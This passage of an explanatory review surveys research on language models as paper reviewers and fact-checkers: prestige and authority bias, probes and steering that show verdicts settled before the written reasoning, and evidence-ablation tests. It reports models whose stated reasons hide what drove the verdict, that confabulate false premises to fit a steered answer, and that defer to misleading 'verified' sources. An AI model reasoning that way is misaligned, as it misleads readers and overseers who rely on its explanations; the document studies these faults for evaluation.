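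Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of names or affiliations on scores. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to a 2026 machine-learning conference. Qwen's average score was 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral's scores varied as little. But when working from text alone, both models also gave averages between 7.0 and 7.2 to groups of papers that human reviewers had rated anywhere from 3.4 to 6.8. A reviewer who gives almost every paper a 7 will show no prestige bias, so this null result is weak evidence that names don't matter.

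### Newer models

The models in these reviewing audits date from 2024 and early 2025. The effects look smaller in 2026 models tested on related tasks, at least when the model has a text to judge.

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of ten papers and asked which one best answered a research question. They then swapped the journals, citation counts and author details between prominent and obscure papers. GPT-5.4 changed its recommendation in 22.4% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24.8%, Gemini 3 Flash in 26.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, in 63.2%.

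Each of these figures compares one answer with another, so some of the changes are probably random. Jinadu et al. also gave middling papers inflated credentials. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked these papers slightly less often than chance, which is hard to reconcile with a strong bias toward prestige.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested the effect of calling an assistant an expert. Models answered yes-or-no questions about medical, scientific and legal texts, and another assistant then argued for the opposite answer. The argument was always the same, but some prompts described the assistant as a specialist in the field. The newer models in the study, Claude-Opus-4.8, GPT-5.6-terra, Gemini-3.6-Flash and Grok-4.5, sided with the assistant an average of 2.0 percentage points more often when it was described as a specialist. None of the four increases was significant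 on its own. For three older models, the increases were between 4.4 and 5.6 points.

Labels can have a much larger effect when the model has no text to check. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked trivia questions and added a note saying that "the verified source" gave a wrong answer as correct. In seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of answers that had been right without it. A hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer had less effect in the five open models. Most models also accepted the wrong answer less often when it came from a user claiming to be a domain expert.

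Some deference is reasonable here, because the prompt called the source verified and the models could check it only against what they had learned in training. Deference becomes a problem when a search tool returns a false page with the word "verified" on it.

Reading a model's written reasons is a poor way to check for prestige bias, because the reasons rarely acknowledge the influence of labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), older models compared pairs of answers under different labels. They preferred answers labeled as coming from experts to those from other humans, humans to language models, and language models to unknown sources, but their reasons acknowledged the label in only 0% to 1% of cases. Jinadu et al. found that telling models to ignore all signs of prestige cut mentions of prestige from 31.6% to 7.6% of justifications, while the share of recommendations that changed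 fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%.

### Labels that do not signal quality

A source label can change a model's verdict even when it doesn't imply that the text is better or worse. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on controversial topics. Each model rated every statement without a source and under nine different labels, giving 192,000 ratings in total. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%.

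All four models agreed less with a text when its author was described as "a person from China". The drop was largest for Deepseek, a Chinese model, at 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. In one case, Deepseek rated its agreement with an argument for Taiwanese independence at 85% when the argument came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Whether an opinion suits the speaker has no bearing on whether the argument is good. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends running the same question with and without the source, which would reveal such a gap.

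Models don't always favour people with high status. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 75% to 87% of the time, mainly favouring poorer countries. Two small open models preferred the Global North. When the people differed in academic rank, most models favoured PhD candidates over professors. The models were deciding whom to help, so these results don't show how they would judge a paper from a poor country or by a junior author.

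### Why removing the names may not work

Deleting the names may not remove their influence on the verdict, because the model may recognise the paper. GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' audit. It had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after its training cutoff, but its training data already included earlier drafts and press coverage. Howell et al. had to change the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone. Hiding names is still easier with a model that sees only the text it receives than with a human reviewer, but a model with a search tool could find the authors by looking up the title.

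A model may also be able to guess the author of a paper it has never seen. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed Qwen2.5-72B a title, an abstract and five possible authors. It picked the right one 42% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Twenty human researchers were right 11% of the time. That is below chance, which suggests that something about the task misled them, so the gap between humans and the model may be exaggerated.

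The model did much worse when the other four candidates worked on very similar topics. In the hardest version, its shortlists averaged 2.78 names and included the true author about 51% of the time. Random shortlists of that size would include the author about 56% of the time. The model was probably matching topics to people, which may identify the research group but not the author.

Prestige bias also looks smaller than it is when blinded referees recognise the author. In Blank's trial, nearly half of the referees who were supposed to be blind could name the author. If recognising a name has the same effect as seeing it printed, comparing the blinded and unblinded groups captures only about half of the true effect. The estimate that Card and DellaVigna cite is adjusted for this, but the adjustment makes it less precise.

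### Is prestige evidence of quality?

Howell and colleagues argue that any effect of prestige in their audit was bias, because the text was identical, so the university carried no information about it. But the model did not know that the researchers had assigned the universities at random. A reviewer who can't judge a paper perfectly may have good reason to consider the author's record.

The philosopher Remco Heesen worked out how much weight the record should get. In the model of Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, each author's papers have an average quality *μ*, and individual papers vary around it with variance *s*². A reviewer's report *r* equals the paper's true quality plus a random error with variance *e*². An editor who knows the author's average should estimate the paper's quality as

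estimate = (*s*² × *r* + *e*² × *μ*) / (*s*² + *e*²)

If both variances are 1 and the report scores the paper at 2, the estimate is 1.5 for an author whose average is 1 and 0.5 for an author whose average is −1. An editor who accepts papers with estimates above 1 would accept the first author's paper and reject the second's, although the reports were the same. If the report is perfectly accurate, *e*² is zero and the estimate equals the report's score, so the author's record has no effect.

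For an unknown author, the editor has to rely on the field's average. Heesen proves that the accepted papers of known authors will then be better on average than those of unknown authors, even if the two groups are equally good overall. Readers benefit because the editor makes fewer mistakes about known authors. Heesen still considers the practice unjust to good authors whom the editor doesn't know, and an editor who is also prejudiced against some group can cancel the benefit.

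The argument also depends on the field. Readers of a laboratory study have to trust that the experiment happened as described, so the author's record is relevant. A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, so a reader who has checked it learns nothing more from the author's name.

The formula implies that the worse an AI reviewer is at reading papers, the more it should rely on names. Heavy reliance on a name is therefore justified only when the reviewer has examined the paper poorly.

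The model's view of the author's record also has to be accurate. Howell and colleagues asked a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors. It gave tenure far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford than to those at the two less prestigious universities. According to Howell and colleagues, tenure is actually more common at institutions that do less research. A reviewer who relied on associations like these would have a partly wrong prior.

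Human referees, on the other hand, may give authors' records too little weight. Card and DellaVigna studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Among papers with similar referee ratings, those by authors with eight recent publications in major journals received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. Editors corrected for only a small part of this gap.

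Famous authors may attract more citations than their work deserves, so Card and DellaVigna also asked economists to compare pairs of published papers and say how many citations each should have. For prolific authors, the citation ratio the economists preferred was only 2% below the actual one, with a standard error of 5%. This supports the view that the record is informative. But the economists saw the actual citation counts and probably recognised many of the authors, so they may have shared the bias the survey was meant to detect.

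These findings are compatible with the experiments in which famous names helped. A famous name can raise a paper's rating above what anonymous reviewers would give, and that rating can still underpredict the paper's later citations.

Even a well-informed source can make a good judge worse. Suppose a model initially gets a share *a* of yes-or-no questions right. After an expert disagrees, it changes a share *h* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. As Tang and Lin show, its accuracy changes by

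(1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *h*

Suppose a model starts with accuracy *a*, then corrects a share *b* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *h* of its right ones after hearing from the expert. Its accuracy rises only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that starts at 90% accuracy must therefore be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one if it is to improve. In one test, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% accuracy. It corrected 70% of its wrong answers but abandoned 27.7% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points.

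An author's name is a fair prior when it provides information that the text can't, and when it affects the verdict less as the evidence in the text becomes clearer. The name replaces examination when it determines the verdict regardless of the text. To tell these cases apart, researchers can give a model a sound and a flawed version of the same paper, each under a famous and an unknown name. If the flaw lowers the rating by about as much under both names, the model is still responding to the text. If the flaw lowers the rating only under the unknown name, the model is relying on the famous name instead. Alharbi combined names with planted errors, and the names made no difference to how many errors the models found. But the models found so few errors under any name that they were doing little examination in the first place, so the names had little to replace.

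## Is the verdict fixed before the model writes its reasons?

The experiments on names compared finished verdicts, so they can't show when the model settled on them. A written chain of thought doesn't show this either, because the model may have written it to justify a verdict it had already reached. Researchers have instead measured the model's internal activity before it starts writing, or interrupted its reasoning and made it answer immediately.

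### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The activations reflect the text so far, and the model uses them to compute the next token. A probe is a small classifier that detects a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to appear before the model answers "yes".

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a very simple probe on five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Unlike newer reasoning models, these were not trained to reason at length before answering. Every prompt contained a yes-or-no question and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the final colon, then let it write its reasoning and answer.

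They did this for 500 training questions on each task. They averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

The result, *w*, points from a typical "no" state to a typical "yes" state. For each of 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activations at the colon aligned with *w*. Close alignment predicts a "yes" answer.

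They scored these predictions by AUC, the area under the curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to a random question it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Task | Average AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
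|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probe worked almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning barely improved accuracy. It worked worst on logical deduction, where the models apparently had to work out the answer as they wrote.

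A model can still change an answer that a probe predicted early if the reasoning in front of it points to a different one. Cox and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis and made them answer straight away. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of answers changed, so the models mostly didn't need their reasoning. But when the researchers instead substituted reasoning with a planted mistake, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, the task where the probe's predictions were almost perfect.

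### Changing the answer by steering

The pattern that a probe finds could be a by-product that plays no part in producing the answer. To test this, researchers change the pattern and see whether the answer changes too, a technique called steering. Cox et al. added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every token the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *w*

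A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers pushed the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. For comparison, they also pushed it equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*.

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of the paper, reported in its abstract that steering flipped over 50% of answers. The revised paper says only that it "often" flips them. The 50% figure means little by itself, because steering hard in any direction can damage the model until it is guessing, and guessing between two options flips half of the answers. Steering in random directions did tend towards that rate. The better evidence is that the probe's direction flipped more answers than random directions did, with the widest gap in the two largest models.

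The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have caused some of the flips by directly making "yes" or "no" more likely, rather than by changing a verdict the model had formed earlier.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning went wrong in two notable ways. In confabulation, the model generated a false premise that supported the answer. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In non-entailment, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

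In a random sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5-mini classed 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 as having only false premises (confabulation), 40 as having only a conclusion that didn't follow (non-entailment), and 5 as sound. When it classified them again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Confabulation is the most worrying fault for someone reading an AI fact-check, because the conclusion follows from the premises and the reader can only find the error by checking whether the premises are true.

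### Stopping the model mid-reasoning

In forced answering, researchers let the model write part of its reasoning, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and add the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. Repeating this after every sentence of the reasoning shows when the answer last changed. The method doesn't require access to the model's activations.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this mainly to small reasoning models from the Qwen3 family. The 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer on only 32% of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

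The averages combine tasks with very different results. When Datta and colleagues ignored changes that lasted only a few sentences, the model kept its initial answer on 98.8% of questions about which tool to use, 67% of multiple-choice questions and 63% of search queries, but only 23.5% of questions with a numerical answer. Stopping the model before it had written any reasoning lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the numerical ones.

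A stable answer can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was 5.2% and 48.9% of answers never changed in a lasting way. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another reasoning model. About 59% of the thinking came after the answer was fixed in traces that ended with a wrong answer, compared with about two thirds in traces that ended with a correct one.

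In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the "commitment boundary", the sentence after which a model's confidence rose the most. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the rise at that sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the model usually settled on its answer in one step. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often questioned and rechecked their answers after the boundary, but rarely changed them.

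Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model still gave its original answer 95% of the time. When they cut the reasoning off at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, that rate fell to 61%. The reasoning before the boundary therefore contributed to the answer.

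However, the researchers had discarded every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their results show at what point an answer settles when reasoning is needed, but not how often the model had its answer from the start. Forced answering also makes the model choose an answer at each stop, even if it would have kept deliberating.

The pattern extends to agents, which choose actions as well as answers. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that the preference built up gradually and the preferred action stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text also showed a clear commitment, the preference almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens, so someone reading the reasoning as it appeared would have thought the choice was still open after it had settled.

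### A fact-checker that fills in its verdict first

Most of these experiments used quiz questions, mathematics or logic. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, studied fact-checking with an unusual kind of model, the diffusion language model. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. A diffusion model can therefore complete the verdict before the justification, even if the verdict comes last on the page.

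Devasier gave one such model, LLaDA-8B, 500 real-world claims with the relevant evidence and asked for a verdict and a short justification. LLaDA filled in the verdict within the first few steps, even when instructed to put the justification first. Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had completed a set share of the justification.

| Share of the justification completed before the verdict | Accuracy |
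|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The model often had the right verdict early, then wrote something mistaken in the justification and changed the verdict to match. (The first quarter made no difference because it was mostly formatting.)

Devasier also set the verdict to the wrong answer and had the model write a justification for it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. In one justification, the model rejected the true claim that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. It gave the date as September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

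When LLaDA predicted the verdict from these flawed justifications, it was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by human fact-checkers. The human justifications probably made the verdict easy to guess. LLaDA's verdict therefore came early but still depended on what the model wrote next, much like the answers about anachronisms.

LLaDA's accuracy fell to 71.9% when it had room for only about 48 tokens of justification and Devasier forced it to write in an order it would not otherwise have followed, so the drop is not a general argument against prompts that demand evidence first. The requested order mattered little for two ordinary models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first, while Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% and 88.0%. Qwen3-8B had its reasoning mode switched on, so it could reason before writing either part.

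### Verdicts that change late

The clearest examples of late changes in verdict come from simulated court cases. In a five-day training project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz used Claude to write 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence and gave them to small and medium-sized open models. They inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence of one model's reasoning and compared the scores the model gave to "innocent" and "guilty".

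In one case, police had found 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat, and he said it was all for his own use. The model's leaning jumped towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and the equipment in the flat, then swung back after the next sentence gave his explanation for the scales and bags. The leaning sometimes changed meaningfully in the final sentences.

This looks much more like deliberation than post-rationalization. But the project was small and concentrated on ambiguous cases, where we would most expect a model to waver, and JeaniceK and colleagues don't report how often the late changes occurred.

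Results are similar in arithmetic. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes stopping small Qwen 2.5 models partway through school mathematics problems. The models were right 14% of the time after two steps and 27% after three, and reached their full accuracy of 56% only at the end of the chain. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test to step-by-step calculations, counting an answer as settled only once it is correct at one stopping point and every later one. By this test, models usually settled near the end. They could often give the right answer straight after the prompt, but then gave a wrong one when stopped partway through.

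### Easy and hard questions, older and newer models

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in how difficult their questions were. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used probes and forced answering, and also had another model read the reasoning and identify when the reasoning had reached an answer.

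On a general knowledge test, the probe could predict the final answer long before the reading model could. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. On a question about the term "New World Order", for example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed the same.

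On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, although the difference between the two tests was less clear for GPT-OSS 120B. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could also predict answers to the general knowledge test earlier for the largest model than for the smaller ones, probably because the largest model could recall more of the answers. The same question can therefore require reasoning from one model but only recall from another.

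Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the difficulty of the task. This contradicts Boppana and colleagues less than it seems to, because Scalena and colleagues had removed the questions their models could answer without reasoning, and the early answers in *Reasoning Theater* came mostly from such questions.

It is less clear whether reasoning models settle on a verdict later than older instruction-tuned models do. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on gpt-oss-20b, the probe did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. They suggest that a reasoning model works out more of its answer in the text. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) left the same model out of their steering experiments because its architecture requires a different technique. Cox and colleagues'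 steering may therefore have failed for technical reasons.

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a tool. A probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and which way the decision was steered. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

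In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem in its reasoning, then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

Choosing a tool is easier than solving a hard problem, and Datta and colleagues also found that such choices hardly ever change. But a fact-checking model may be choosing whether to search at all, and if it decides early not to, the evidence never reaches it.

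### Deciding before reasoning is not deciding before reading

In every experiment that measures a verdict before the reasoning starts, the model has already processed its whole prompt, including any evidence it contains. LLaDA had all the evidence for each claim when it filled in the verdict, and the model in the court cases had the full indictment. Similarly, a fact-checker can reasonably make up their mind after reading three sources and before writing down their reasons.

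The early verdict can come from the model's weights or from something it has just read. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), prompts hint at an answer, and probes predict before the reasoning starts whether the model will rationalize the hinted option. If the model has settled on the hinted answer by then, the prompt caused it to. So when a verdict comes early, the written reasons and any citations attached after the answer may not have produced it, but evidence the model had already read could have.

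*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) compares a model's activations just before the verdict when the prompt contains all the evidence, some of it, or only the claim. The less evidence the prompt contained, the closer the base model's activations were to their claim-only state. The evidence had therefore affected the model before it wrote anything. But we can't infer from the similarity of two states which verdict each would lead to.

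A more direct experiment would probe the same model twice during one reading. The prompt would give the instruction to judge, then the claim, then the evidence. In an ordinary left-to-right model, the activations at the end of the claim can't contain anything from the evidence, because the model hasn't reached it yet. Researchers would probe the model there, probe it again after the evidence, and then let it reason and answer. (This wouldn't work with LLaDA, where every position in the text can influence every other.)

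The evidence has to vary independently of the claim. If it always agrees with what the model already believes, a probe applied after the claim will predict the final verdict very well even if the model reads the evidence carefully. A case is informative when the model leans towards "false" after the claim and then receives strong evidence that the claim is true.

| Probe after the claim | Probe after the evidence | Final verdict | Likely explanation |
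|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The model settled before reading, and the evidence didn't move it |
| False | True | True | The evidence changed the verdict before the reasoning began |
| False | False | True | The model changed its verdict while reasoning |
| False | True | False | The evidence changed the model's leaning, but the reasoning reversed it |

Each position would need its own probe. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a probe trained on some prompts predicted a model's leaning less well on prompts with different wording, even though the information was still there. A probe can also miss a verdict the model has formed, so researchers should check its results by forcing an answer at both positions.

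Steering would add a test of cause and effect. Researchers could push the model towards "false" while it reads the claim, stop before the evidence begins, and measure how strong the evidence has to be to overcome the push. Stopping there would also avoid the problem in Cox and colleagues' experiment, where the push continued into the answer.

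## Does a fact-checking verdict change when the evidence is removed or reversed?

Researchers have tested fact-checking models by deleting the evidence or replacing it with evidence for the opposite conclusion. A model that relied on the original evidence should answer that it can't tell after the deletion and reverse its verdict after the replacement. Unlike probing, these tests don't require access to the model's activations, so they work on commercial models.

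### Labelling claims without seeing the evidence

Fact-checking programs could do surprisingly well without evidence even before chatbots existed. FEVER is a large public dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia pages, each labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the labels from the claims alone. It got 61.7% right, while always choosing the same label would have got 33.3%. A leading system that also read the evidence scored only about eight percentage points higher.

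The people who wrote the false claims often just negated true ones. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted", so a program could learn to reject claims by their wording. BERT may also have retained some of the facts from its original training, which included Wikipedia. But when Schuster and colleagues removed the word representations that a simpler classifier had taken from other text, its score fell by only about three points, so wording probably mattered more than retained facts.

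They then built a test in which the claim alone gave no clue to the verdict. For example, they took the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence confirming it, then wrote a second claim, that Roth is American, and a sentence confirming that. Combining both claims with both sentences gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted. Every claim appears once with each label, so a program that ignores the evidence would score only 50% on average. The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs. A version of BERT that read the evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

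These programs learned their shortcuts from FEVER itself. Even without training on FEVER, a modern language model can take another shortcut, because it may have memorized the facts.

### Deleting the sentences a model cites

Deng, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* with a procedure called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again with the rest, repeating this for four rounds. They used only claims whose correct label is "supported" or "refuted", so a model that goes by the evidence should start with the right label and switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

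Immediate sensitivity measures how much accuracy drops after the first deletion. If *a*₀ is the accuracy with all the sentences and *a*₁ is the accuracy after the first deletion, then

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀

Sensitivity ranges from 0% for a model that never abandons its verdict to 100% for one that always does. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, started at 83.08% accuracy on FEVER and had a sensitivity of 43.79%. After the first deletion, which removed every sentence it had cited, it still gave the correct label for 83.08% × (1 − 0.4379), or about 46.7%, of all claims.

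One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers deleted the sentence that established this, a Llama model kept its verdict and cited a different sentence that did not establish it. In other cases, models kept the verdict but cited nothing, or cited sentence numbers that did not exist.

The table shows the results on FEVER. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and sensitivity scores, and lower numbers are better in both.

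| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | Immediate sensitivity | Accuracy after first deletion | Accuracy after fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08% | 43.79% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24% | 54.91% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19% | 66.95% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78% | 75.15% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18% | 10.75% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
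| Llama-3.1-8B after REAL training | 95.66% | 99.06% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. This fits GPT-4o-mini and Llama better than Qwen and Gemini, since GPT-4o-mini and Llama still got 19% and 27% of the claims right after four deletions. The conclusion is too strong for Qwen and Gemini, whose verdicts had almost disappeared by the fourth round. A model reciting from memory would have kept giving verdicts. These two more likely relied on other evidence in the remaining sentences that seemed good enough, and stopped when it ran out.

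### Higher accuracy, lower sensitivity

The most worrying result is in the fifth row of the table. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama in the ordinary way, training it further on FEVER claims with their evidence and correct labels. Accuracy rose by 13 points, but sensitivity fell from 43.79% to 10.75%. Judged by accuracy alone, this model would be one of the best fact-checkers in the study, yet it performed almost as well without the sentences it cited.

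Memory is probably not the only reason. Deng and colleagues left out all claims labelled "not enough information", so the ordinary fine-tuning data apparently contained no cases where that was the right answer. The model may have learned to choose between "supported" and "refuted" whatever evidence it was given. On FEVER, it is also fairly easy to choose between those two labels from the claim alone. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that an older classifier trained only on the claims reached 79.09% on the two-label version, compared with 92.24% for one that was also given the evidence. The fine-tuned Llama could have learned the same cues from the claims' wording.

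However, wording specific to FEVER can't be the whole explanation, because sensitivity was also below 10% on three datasets of scientific, climate and Covid-19 claims that the model had not been trained on.

### Training on missing evidence

Deng and colleagues' remedy, called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), shows the model each claim twice during training. The first time, the sentences are complete and the target is the correct label with the right citations. The second time, the relevant sentences are missing and the target is "not enough information" with no citations. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

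*L* = −log P(*l*\*, *E*\* | *c*, *S*) − log P(NEI, ∅ | *c*, *S* \ *E*\*)

Here *c* is the claim, *S* is the full set of sentences, *l*\* is the correct label and *E*\* is the set of sentences that establish it. NEI stands for "not enough information", ∅ means that the model cites nothing, and *S* \ *E*\* is *S* with the sentences in *E*\* removed. Each term is close to zero when the model gives the target answer a high probability, and grows as that probability falls.

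Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the evidence, but gives "not enough information" a probability of only 0.1 without it. The first loss term is about 0.11 and the second about 2.30. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, so it would have little left to correct. REAL also uses the second, which heavily penalises the model for answering without evidence.

The second kind of example is correct only if no other supporting sentence remains, but FEVER's annotators usually marked enough evidence to settle a claim without marking all of it. Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models look for more evidence and added any sentence that at least two of them picked. This step improved the citations on other datasets, but the paired examples produced nearly all of the gain in sensitivity. Without the extra evidence, sensitivity on FEVER was still 98.82%.

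REAL raised sensitivity to 99.06% on FEVER and to between 92% and 96% on the three other datasets. Its accuracy was half a point lower than ordinary fine-tuning's on FEVER, but almost ten points lower on the climate claims (74.86% against 84.45%).

This shows that a small model can learn to stop when the evidence is missing. But the training rewarded almost exactly the behaviour the test measures. A model could pass by checking whether the sentences contain anything relevant and, if they do, answering from memory. To rule this out, someone would have to test the trained model on relevant sentences that contradict what it remembers.

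### Correct and misleading evidence

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, ran a test of this kind on seven other models. Their method, PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), first asks a model for its closed-book verdict several times. They count the model as confident if it gives the same verdict every time and as uncertain otherwise. They then divide each of these groups by whether the verdict is right or wrong, which gives four possible states.

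If the closed-book verdict is wrong, the model next receives correct evidence. The correction rate is the share of these claims that it then gets right. If the closed-book verdict is right, the model receives misleading evidence, which GPT-4o wrote by swapping names in the real evidence or changing its meaning. The persistence rate is the share of these claims that the model still gets right. The margin compares the two:

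margin = correction rate − (1 − persistence rate)

A positive margin means that correct evidence fixes the model's mistakes more often than misleading evidence creates new ones. When confident, DeepSeek-v3 had a correction rate of 40.75% and a persistence rate of 71.70%, which gives a margin of about 0.12. The published margin for each model is the sum of its margins for confident and uncertain cases, so it can range from −2 to 2.

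| Model | Confident and wrong: accepted correct evidence | Confident and right: gave in to misleading evidence | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 41% | 28% | +0.235 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44% | 44% | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 51% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 49% | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 28% | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 60% | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 31% | 70% | −0.661 |

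Models that were confidently wrong accepted correct evidence only about 25% to 44% of the time. When confident, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B were more than twice as likely to accept misleading evidence as to accept a correction. All seven models corrected themselves more often when they had been uncertain, which is consistent with Bayes' rule, although the difference for Mistral was only one percentage point.

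Good closed-book accuracy was no protection. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly from memory, the best of the seven, but after it saw the misleading evidence it was still right on only 45%. DeepSeek-v3 started at 64% and also ended at 45%. (Qwen's rates varied a great deal between runs, so its exact position in the table means little.)

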